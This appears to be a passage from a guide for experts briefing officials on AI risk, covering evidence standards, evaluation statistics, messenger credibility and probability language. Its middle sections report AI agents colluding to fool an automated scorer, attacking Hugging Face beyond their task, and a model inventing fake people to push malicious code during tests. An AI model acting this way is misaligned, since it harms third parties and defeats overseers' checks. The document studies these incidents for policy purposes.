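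Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process regulation governs how they do it, as a nutrition labelling requirement does. They argue that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces information. They list 15 process measures, including registration of the largest systems, independent risk assessments, written shutdown procedures, whistleblower protection and incident reports. As of February 2025, Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one of the 15, a government AI institute.

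Companies object that the paperwork is a burden and will lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it, and that if the information persuades a legislature to go further, evidence-based policy will have worked as intended. But they do not measure the cost, and a small company will probably dispute any claim that it is negligible.

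The two sides have since moved closer together. After his veto, Newsom commissioned an expert review, with Bommasani as one of its two lead writers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts prediction, modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, alongside observed harms. It explains that the science of testing AI is too immature for a standard like medicine's randomised trials. Much like Casper and colleagues, it also recommends third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. California then enacted Senate Bill 53. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, note that it requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control.

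People still disagree about what evidence a government should want before it does something expensive or hard to reverse, such as banning a type of model. An expert who asks for an incident register can rely on much weaker evidence than one who asks for a pause in AI development, so experts should decide what to request before they gather evidence.

### What a quiet record proves

An official will eventually point out that nothing terrible has happened yet. Casper and colleagues answer with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown safely nine times before it broke apart in January 1986. Those safe flights were one reason engineers' warnings did not stop the tenth launch.

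At the usual 95 per cent confidence, ten years without a disaster rule out only a yearly chance above about 26 per cent. This assumes that the chance, *p*, is the same every year and that one year has no effect on the next. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which equals 5 per cent (one in 20) when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. On the same assumptions, nine safe flights are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent per flight. It would take about 300 quiet years to rule out a yearly chance above 1 per cent.

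The 26 per cent figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. Ten years without an incident are also what we would see if the chance were zero, and the same calculation gives 26 per cent for an alien invasion if we count only the last decade. An expert should use the figure only to answer an official who thinks that a quiet decade proves safety. The calculation's assumptions also fit AI badly, because the systems of the tenth year are far more capable than those of the first, and safeguards may have improved too. The early years are therefore weak evidence of the danger now.

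Experience with dams, oil rigs and power plants shows that high-risk systems often run normally for years before they fail. It can't supply a failure rate for AI, which works nothing like a dam. Critics usually object, fairly, that experts choose the analogies that frighten people and leave out the technologies that turned out to be safe. The best reply is to borrow procedures from other industries but not their failure rates. Bommasani and colleagues do this when they draw on energy and consumer products to argue that government should use a company's expertise but have somebody independent check its safety claims.

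### A causal argument

A causal argument sets out how a disaster would come about. Stix and colleagues give one for loss of control:

1. AI systems go on becoming more capable.
2. Commercial and strategic pressure leads organisations to use them for critical work, with wider access and more permissions.
3. Some systems come to have, or could obtain, enough access to cause a loss of control if anything set it off. The researchers call this a "state of vulnerability".
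4. Something sets it off. It may be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its makers did not intend, or it may be an ordinary malfunction.

They conclude that society will very likely face such a threat at some point, because malfunctions would occur even if somebody completely solved misalignment. They give no probability or date.

A chain of plausible steps can still be improbable, as a sceptic will point out. If each of the four steps had an 80 per cent chance once the previous one had happened, the whole chain would have a 41 per cent chance, and at 50 per cent a step it would have a 6 per cent chance. But people can check the steps separately, and a government has to block only one of them to stop the chain. Stix and colleagues suggest starting with permissions, by giving a system no more access than its task requires. The question of timing is harder for them to answer.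 Almost any possible accident becomes likely given unlimited time, so a minister with a five-year term may reasonably ask in which decade they expect this one.

The phrase "loss of control" also needs defining early, particularly for a defence audience. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in defence documents it can mean that an enemy has taken over a weapon. Stix and colleagues divide the AI version into three degrees. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They worry that using one term for all three is "crying wolf" and will lead officials to discount the serious cases too.

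### Evaluations

Evaluations can check some of the steps directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls testing what a model will do when it has an opportunity to misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what it can do. Even so, CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found cheating in at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks. In AISI's evaluations, every leading model either cheated or tried to.

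Such a result shows that a model has a tendency under stated conditions, but not how often the tendency appears elsewhere. Officials often object that researchers contrived the conditions to get a headline. A good reply is to explain how much the result should change a reasonable person's mind, which depends on how much more likely the result is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Suppose that an official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain kind of model would disable its monitoring in real use. The model then fails a test. Experts judge that 60 per cent of dangerous models would fail it, and 20 per cent of harmless ones, so failure is three times likelier if the danger is real. Imagine 1,000 such models:

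| | Fail the test | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| All | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 that fail, 30 are dangerous, which is about 14 per cent. The official should therefore raise the estimate from 5 per cent to 14. That is far from certainty, but it may be enough to justify a closer look. If the model had passed, the estimate would have fallen to 20 in 780, or 2.6 per cent.

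A second failure would raise the 14 per cent to about 32 per cent, but only if the second test were independent of the first. Ten versions of one scenario provide evidence closer to that of a single test than of ten. The ratio of three is a judgement. If dangerous models recognised the test and behaved safely so often that only 20 per cent failed, the ratio would be one, and neither a pass nor a failure should change anyone's estimate. Experts who disagree about an evaluation often disagree about this ratio, and saying so saves time.

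### The Hugging Face attack

Incidents outside the laboratory persuade people more easily than tests do. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test and became an incident when it reached another company's computers.

On 7 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started a large evaluation of how well its AI agents could break into software. The designers of the exercise estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken in the permitted way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI was not running the check that they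 were trying to defeat. On 11 July hundreds of agents began attacking Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, but joined in anyway. About 700 took part in all, and they reached private databases and code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which total is used. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing in September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). On that figure, 7 per cent joined. METR's written report gives "tens of thousands" of agents, which would make it less than 4 per cent, and OpenAI withheld some of the exact quantities. Most of those agents never used the message board, however. Among the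 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. All three percentages are defensible, but a briefer who quotes one without its denominator risks misleading the audience. The reported number of attackers has also risen from the one or two in early accounts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

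METR discloses the limits of its inquiry. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and left much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the researchers.

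The OpenAI/Hugging Face incident is good evidence that AI agents can cooperate for days on a project nobody gave them, but poor evidence of a leap in hacking skill. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* argues that the attack needed no more skill than the leading models were already known to have. The incident was probably a "deviation" on Stix and colleagues' scale, since Hugging Face regained control of its systems within days.

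OpenAI should fix its test, which a sceptic can call badly designed. But companies want to put agents in ordinary workplaces, and those also have impossible tasks and carelessly set permissions.

### The UK institute's test

Less than two weeks later, AISI had an incident of its own. It had given seven models the same type of security challenge, with access to the open internet, in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and affected or targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

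Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. By the same calculation as for quiet years, that result is still compatible with a rate of up to about 7 per cent, if those models were all alike.

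AISI's errors in some of the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. These errors don't explain every case, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

Anthropic has also searched its own records, and the results show how easily a frequency can mislead. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which its models might have reached the internet found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which the first scan had missed, and describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, whereas four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second figure is less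 reassuring than it looks because the wider search included many transcripts of other kinds of work, in which a model may have had little opportunity to break into anything.

### From tests to ordinary use

In both the Hugging Face attack and the British test, the testers had switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity when the public uses a model. They did so, as is common practice, to measure the most a model could do. METR thinks the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions against Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. AISI has no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests and cannot yet say how likely it would be. It would therefore be wrong to tell a legislator that Mythos 5 will attack strangers in a fifth of the jobs it is given.

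The tests are a better guide to what a model will attempt than to what it will achieve in public use. Switching off a filter removes a barrier but does not instruct a model to invent false identities. Not everyone uses models with the filters on. Developers use their most capable models internally, often for months before public release, according to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, and a thief who stole a model could run it without any filters. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) raises the broader concern that people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised.

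Another possibility is that the model thought it was in a simulation and that nobody real would suffer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their results make the model's belief that it was in a simulation a poor excuse for attacking, but they can't settle how it would act if it were sure that the people were real, because the replays were simulations too.

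Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models realised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the second explanation is right, the improvement is very weak evidence of safety.

A legislator could safely repeat this sentence: "With its safety filters off, a leading AI model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs, and nobody knows how often it would do so with the filters on." It is less exciting than "AI goes rogue", but a hostile witness could not refute it. An expert should be equally plain about the limits of what AI can do. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* notes that METR, in a May 2026 report, did not think the agents of the time could take over, because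 they lacked the judgement and reliability to withstand a serious investigation.

### Expert synthesis

A legislator who has heard five specialists disagree may want to know what the field as a whole thinks. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ too much for any one expert to represent the field. A synthesis such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more useful, because people who disagree have already argued over its wording. More than 30 writers produced it, and outside specialists read the early drafts. Later drafts went to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and to reviewers from civil society and from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

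The list of contributors is worth showing to a sceptical staffer, because a claim that got past people with such different views is unlikely to be one faction's talking point. Casper and Bommasani both belonged to the writing group, despite their dispute over evidence. Sayash Kapoor was also in the group and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, although in their book *AI Snake Oil* they call it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI.

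However, a synthesis adds no new observations and dates quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Five months later many of OpenAI's agents were running for days. Critics also suspect that such panels overstate the risk because they attract people who already worry about AI, or understate it because a text everyone can accept must leave out whatever is alarming. The process only partly answers these complaints. The writers had the final say over the text and did not have to satisfy every reviewer, but the report does not necessarily represent the views of any one of them. An expert can use the report for the settled background and present newer incidents separately, with their dates.

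### An evidence file for one warning

A causal argument also helps organise the rest of the evidence, because it shows which step each piece supports. The table organises the evidence this way for the first section's invented warning that AI agents on a government network might ignore a stop order.

| Step in the argument | Best evidence | How strong it is | What would weaken the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
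| Agents sometimes act outside their instructions | METR's account of the Hugging Face attack; AISI's test | Strong, for tests with filters off | Many varied trials with no violation, on models that cannot tell they are in a test |
| They would do so in routine office work | Inference from those tests | Weak | A year of agency logs that somebody has properly searched |
| A stop order might fail | None from a government network | Unknown | A drill in which an operator halts every agent |
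| The failure would do serious harm | A list of what the agents can reach | Different for each agency | Permissions that keep agents away from critical systems |

The official's decision depends at least as much on the third row, where there is no evidence, as on the first. An expert may still be tempted to fill the briefing with the first row, where the evidence is best and the stories are vivid. A department could run the stop drill on its own network without accepting any claim about superintelligence. If an agent kept running, the department would have found a fault it needed to fix anyway.

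## Choosing who delivers the warning

Few officials can check the evidence themselves, so they judge the person who presents it. They ask whether the speaker is in a position to know, and what the speaker gains if people believe the warning. The people who know most about unreleased AI models work for the companies that build them, so they often have a stake in whether officials believe the warning.

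### How a conflict of interest changes belief

Several experiments have measured how much a suspected motive reduces a speaker's credibility. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues gave 439 college students 12 scientific claims, each credited to a named scientist. The claims were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have a firm opinion. Six of them were followed by a sentence criticising the study or the scientist, and the students rated every claim on a six-point scale.

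Belief fell by 0.59 of a point when the students learned that the scientist had a financial tie to the product, by 0.63 when they learned that the study had a serious flaw, and by 0.70 when they learned that the scientist had fabricated data for it. The differences between these figures are too small to be reliable, so a consulting fee reduced belief about as much as fraud did. Calling the scientist sloppy, or a graduate of a weak university, made almost no difference.

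Professionals also react to conflicts of interest. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, showed hospital clinicians one of two versions of a fictional antidepressant study. Those whose version disclosed both conflicts of interest and ghostwriting rated it about 31 per cent less credible, and the ghostwriting probably explains some of the fall. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, found that people thought a food-safety study less fair and less legitimate if a food company was one of the partners. They also cite earlier research in which patients seem almost as willing to join clinical trials that have such conflicts, so lower trust on a questionnaire may not always change what people do.

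None of these experiments involved legislators or AI. The paid scientists in the Barnes experiment also said things that suited their funders, whereas an AI executive who warns of extinction seems to be speaking against the interests of their own business. Many officials still don't believe such warnings, because they doubt that the warnings hurt the business.

### Who can speak

| Speaker | What they know at first hand | What they may gain |
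|---|---|---|
| Company executive | Unreleased models, plans and budgets | A higher valuation, or rules that burden smaller rivals |
| Current employee | Unreleased models and daily practice, often within one team | Pay and shares, which speaking out may put at risk |
| Former employee | The same, up to the day they left | Attention, a new career, sometimes shares they kept |
| Academic scientist | The methods and the published research | Grants, standing, sometimes a rival project |
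| Independent evaluator | Their own tests, with whatever access a company allowed | Future access and more demand for testing |
| Official expert panel | The published evidence and the range of opinion | Little as a group, though members have interests of their own |
| Campaigner | Mostly what other people have published | Donations and the policy they want |

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council heard from two of the best-known AI executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said much the same. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, replied that governments could not ignore them "because they are right", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said such worries were no reason to pause development or create new global governance.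 He was restating his government's policy, so a more credible speaker would probably have got the same answer.

President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. A warning that goes against the speaker's own interest can therefore make listeners more suspicious, because they start looking for a hidden motive.

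Congress has been more receptive to employees, and members were citing Jacob Coxon's warning within days. More than 1,100 staff at leading AI firms also signed a petition in July asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and one of the founders of modern AI, is the academic whom governments have backed most visibly. Canada and Germany gave CAN$300 million to LawZero, his non-profit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design (The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026)). The funding is a sign of trust, but it also gives him a financial stake in the warning. He also led the *International AI Safety Report*, so a sceptic may question the panel's independence from him. Ministers do cite the report. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology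 secretary, referred to its 2025 edition at the Munich Security Conference when he said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

Independent evaluators have no model to sell, and the Senate took evidence from METR's president in September. But they depend on AI companies for access, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and they often hire from those companies. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he was moving to METR. His inside knowledge makes him a better examiner, but a critic could suspect him of either a grudge against his old employer or lingering loyalty to it.

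Of the possible messengers, campaigners have the least first-hand knowledge, and in Washington they attract partisan suspicion. According to *"I am the Hoax Buster"* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blames the alarm over AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a rich network that he says includes people from the Biden administration. British politicians have been friendlier. Several told the campaign group ControlAI that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

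### Borrowed authority

Speakers who lack standing can draw on the standing of others. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez compares two ways to begin a briefing.

Suppose a briefer tells a politician that AI poses an extinction risk. The politician asks how, and the briefer must then prove an extraordinary claim to somebody who has no reason to trust her. She has to talk about AI escaping human control before she has explained how AI works.

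In the second, she describes a 2023 statement whose signatories wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She hands over the list of names and explains who a few of them are. They include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The politician reads the list, sometimes remarking on a familiar name such as Bill Gates. García Martínez then says that she too was surprised to see the technology's makers there, and asks why they are concerned. By then the politician wants to hear an explanation that would have sounded far-fetched a minute earlier.

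The second opening replaces a claim about AI that the politician can't check with an easily verified one about who signed a document. One in three of the lawmakers she met later backed ControlAI's campaign, but she did not test the openings against each other, so nobody can say how much the list of signatories contributed. The list also doesn't explain why AI is dangerous. A politician who is later asked this by a journalist will need a better answer than "Bill Gates signed something", so the rest of the meeting has to cover the reasons.

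The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement in May 2023, and a briefer should now present it as history. Hinton and Hassabis won their Nobel Prizes the following year, so it is more accurate to say that two signatories have since won the prize than that "Nobel Prize winners" signed. The signatories also agreed on only one sentence. By September 2026, ABC News reported that both Amodei and Altman wanted to slow AI development, and Gates warned of a billion deaths. Bengio accuses Altman, Amodei and Hassabis of having done too little about a risk they often discuss. The signatures are good evidence that serious people share the worry, but not that those people would support a particular bill.

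### Whether extinction warnings serve the industry

García Martínez found that some parliamentarians suspected the chief executives of exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investment. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a more serious accusation in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making.

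Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have improved on the tobacco industry's calls for more research by shifting attention from present harms to future ones. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which addressed problems such as discrimination and deepfakes and threatened the companies' profits. That March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had agreed to. Kayser-Bril says that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

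His argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy, and he thinks it more likely that executives noticed that the story worked. It doesn't depend on them lying either, since a chief executive may sincerely fear extinction and still benefit when politicians conclude that present harms are minor and that only the makers of such powerful machines can manage them. A forecast of catastrophe is also safer for a company than a denial of harm, because no study of today's products can refute the forecast.

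If executives would give the warning whether or not the danger were real, hearing it should not change an official's mind. An evaluation that dangerous and harmless models fail equally often is uninformative for the same reason. An official can fairly treat an executive's warning as weak evidence, particularly if the company is lobbying against rules on its existing products.

Kayser-Bril oversimplifies the history, however. He attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a non-profit organised it, and Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 also gave the makers of the most capable models duties that were missing from the Commission's first draft, so talk of future dangers led to some added regulation. Financial interests do not always push people towards alarm, either. Bengio says he played down the danger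 for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

People's motives for giving a warning can't settle whether they are right. The US Air Force stood to gain from warnings of a missile gap that didn't exist, but consultants also made money from the Year 2000 problem, which involved real faults. An official who distrusts the companies giving a warning should look for people who would lose by giving the same one.

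### The people who left

García Martínez answers doubters by pointing to scientists who have issued the same warning without a company to promote, including Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who have given up large sums to speak.

Coxon is the best-known recent case. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep). He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the charge of hype well, though a hostile questioner could point out that he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer and a competitor of Anthropic.

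Giving up money shows that a speaker believes the warning, but people can be sincere and wrong, as the physicists of 1939 were about Germany's bomb. Those who resign are also likely to be the most worried, so their views may not be typical. But two senior colleagues who stayed at the company shared Coxon's fear and backed him publicly the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. Samuel Marks, another research lead, said that staff were generally more concerned the more senior they were (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

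Coxon would disappoint a committee that wanted a witness to wrongdoing. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that competition would force it to do so later.

David Robinson could tell a committee more about how a company decides to release a model. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. When he resigned, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough", and he wanted them to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)). He argues that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, and that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable (quoted by Bot Mutiny from press coverage of the essay). OpenAI replied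 that it continues to strengthen its safety practices. A committee can ask for the launch records rather than take either side's word.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, drew a stronger conclusion from earlier departures. It argued that if people who think AI safety is the most important problem leave OpenAI, they must have seen that the company had abandoned its commitment to the work. Officials should be careful with that inference, because Coxon left his company without having seen it abandon any commitment.

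In October Bengio (2026) published an open letter urging researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model. He also has an interest in whether these researchers leave, because the letter invites them to join efforts such as LawZero.

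His advice has a drawback for governments that he doesn't discuss. A researcher who leaves can speak more freely, but her knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date within months. If the most worried people all left, officials would hear more warnings from outsiders but fewer from people who had seen the newest systems. Legal protection for employees who report dangers would let some of them speak without resigning.

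### Informing and advocating

Each of these speakers must also decide whether to describe the danger or argue for a remedy. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. set out this choice in *The Honest Broker* (2007), describing four roles a scientist can take. The table applies them to the warning about AI agents that ignore a stop order.

| Role | What the expert does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes findings and leaves others to use them | A paper on how agents respond to stop orders |
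| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions from officials | Telling a staffer how many agents kept running in a test |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one course of action | Asking for an amendment that requires a yearly stop drill |
| Honest broker | Sets out the options and what each would do | Comparing a drill, tighter permissions, new contract terms and doing nothing |

Pielke regards open advocacy as a normal part of democracy. He objects to stealth advocacy, in which an expert presents a political preference as if the science required it. "The evidence shows that we must ban superintelligence" is an example. Evidence may show that superintelligence is dangerous, but how much benefit to give up for safety is a question of values. He also thinks groups usually make better honest brokers than individuals, because covering the options fairly takes several kinds of expertise. The role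 therefore suits an official panel better than a lone researcher who has 20 minutes with a senator.

Advocacy seems to reduce trust in scientists less than many of them fear. In a 2017 experiment, John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for specific policies. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. It did not fall when he supported limits on carbon emissions from power plants, so people may have objected to the nuclear policy rather than to a scientist advocating one. Scientists may also lose trust by stating their values. Two experiments in *Values in environmental research* tested whether people trust scientists less when their conclusions match their declared values, and found moderate support in the first and weak support in the second.

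Refusing to suggest any action also draws criticism. Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, complained that Coxon's warning left out what people should do about it. In October the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "alarmism without solutions" from some in the AI community was "not leadership". When an interviewer mentioned executives who wanted regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Bengio, who agrees with the executives about the danger, had told the Security Council that the companies admit to catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions".

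Bessent's complaint is only partly fair. Amodei had asked the Security Council for common testing standards and a way to verify what models can do. But Bessent's government opposed new regulation, so he probably did not see such proposals as solutions. He was more receptive to a measure his own government could take, since the administration was planning to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. An expert addressing such an official should bring at least one option that the official could adopt without changing policy.

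### Speakers for one warning

The main speaker for the warning about stop orders should probably be an evaluator who has watched agents ignore instructions in tests. An engineer who works on the agency's network should come too, because only an insider knows what the agents there can reach. A former AI company employee would add little unless she had worked on stop controls. A campaigner may secure the meeting, and can then leave the technical questions to the evaluator and the engineer.

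An executive from the company that supplies the agents is a poor choice to present the warning, and an even worse choice to rebut it. The agency can instead ask the supplier in writing whether an operator can halt every agent within a minute, and ask for a demonstration.

The evaluator should begin by disclosing her own interests: "My organisation depends on AI companies for access to their models, and I used to work for one of them." If she also wants the amendment on stop drills, she should say so and keep that request separate from the test results. The disclosure will probably reduce trust in her somewhat, as it did for the researchers in Lacasse and Leo's fictional study. But if she leaves these facts out, an opponent can reveal them later and accuse her of hiding them.

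## Stating probabilities and uncertainty

When an official asks how likely a danger is, the expert can answer with a word ("unlikely"), a number ("30 per cent") or a range ("between 10 and 50 per cent"). People often misunderstand the words. A number is clearer, but it may look more scientific than it is. A range shows more of the uncertainty, though a very wide one gives the official little to act on.

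### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts responsible, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all approved the phrase, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, as Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

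Kent and a colleague drew up a table to give expressions of probability fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would mean about 93 per cent, "probable" about 75, "probably not" about 30 and "almost certainly not" about 7, each with a margin on either side. They wanted writers to keep "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with "serious" or "distinct". Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" thought the table gave language a bogus precision. Kent conceded to them that many readers are poets too, and will miss the intended odds however carefully an analyst picks the word. A survey by Wark, another CIA author, found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions (*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*).

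American intelligence analysts now have an official scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out seven bands:

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A defence official may know this scale by heart, but a legislator probably won't. There may also be a better scale. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reports two studies in which people understood a scale better when researchers had based it on evidence of how readers interpret its words.

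The scale works badly for unlikely catastrophes. A 1 per cent chance of losing a city and a 4 per cent chance would both count as "almost no chance", although the second is four times the first. The scale has no band for risks below 1 per cent. An expert who uses the official term for an unlikely catastrophe should put the number beside it.

Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can put the chance of heads at 50 per cent with high confidence, while someone who knows nothing about an AI agent might give the same chance that it will obey a stop order, but with very low confidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. According to National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons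 programmes was one of several that used terms for confidence without explaining them.

### What happens when officials see numbers

Many intelligence professionals have resisted percentages. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with them in two of its main product lines in 1976, according to a CIA history, but by 2015 its guidance told analysts not to use them to express likelihood. Opponents usually worry that a number makes a guess look rigorous and so encourages leaders to take risks.

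In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether stating odds in words or in numbers affected the decisions of 407 national security officials, mostly American military officers. In one scenario, the militant group ISIS was holding three American aid workers, and the officials had to decide whether to support a rescue. Some read the odds in words, for example that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, while others read them as numbers, such as a 65 per cent chance.

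In a group of 199 officials, average support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale when the odds were given as numbers, and willingness to wait for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Responses shifted in the same direction among people recruited online. The other 208 officials, who also judged a drone strike and a military aid mission, showed no clear overall difference in support. There is little evidence that numbers make leaders reckless, but the evidence that numbers make them cautious is mixed.

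If numerical probabilities do make officials more cautious, the effect on a warning would depend on what the official is asked to do. An official who sees "30 per cent" may hesitate over a costly ban but be more willing to order a test. However, nobody seems to have tried the experiment with an AI policy, and deciding whether to raid a compound is very different from deciding whether to regulate a company.

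In the second half of the study, officials estimated probabilities themselves. Those using percentages made errors about 14 per cent larger than those choosing from seven phrases, chiefly because they gave extreme estimates too often. The weakest forecasters caused most of the difference, and the more accurate half showed none.

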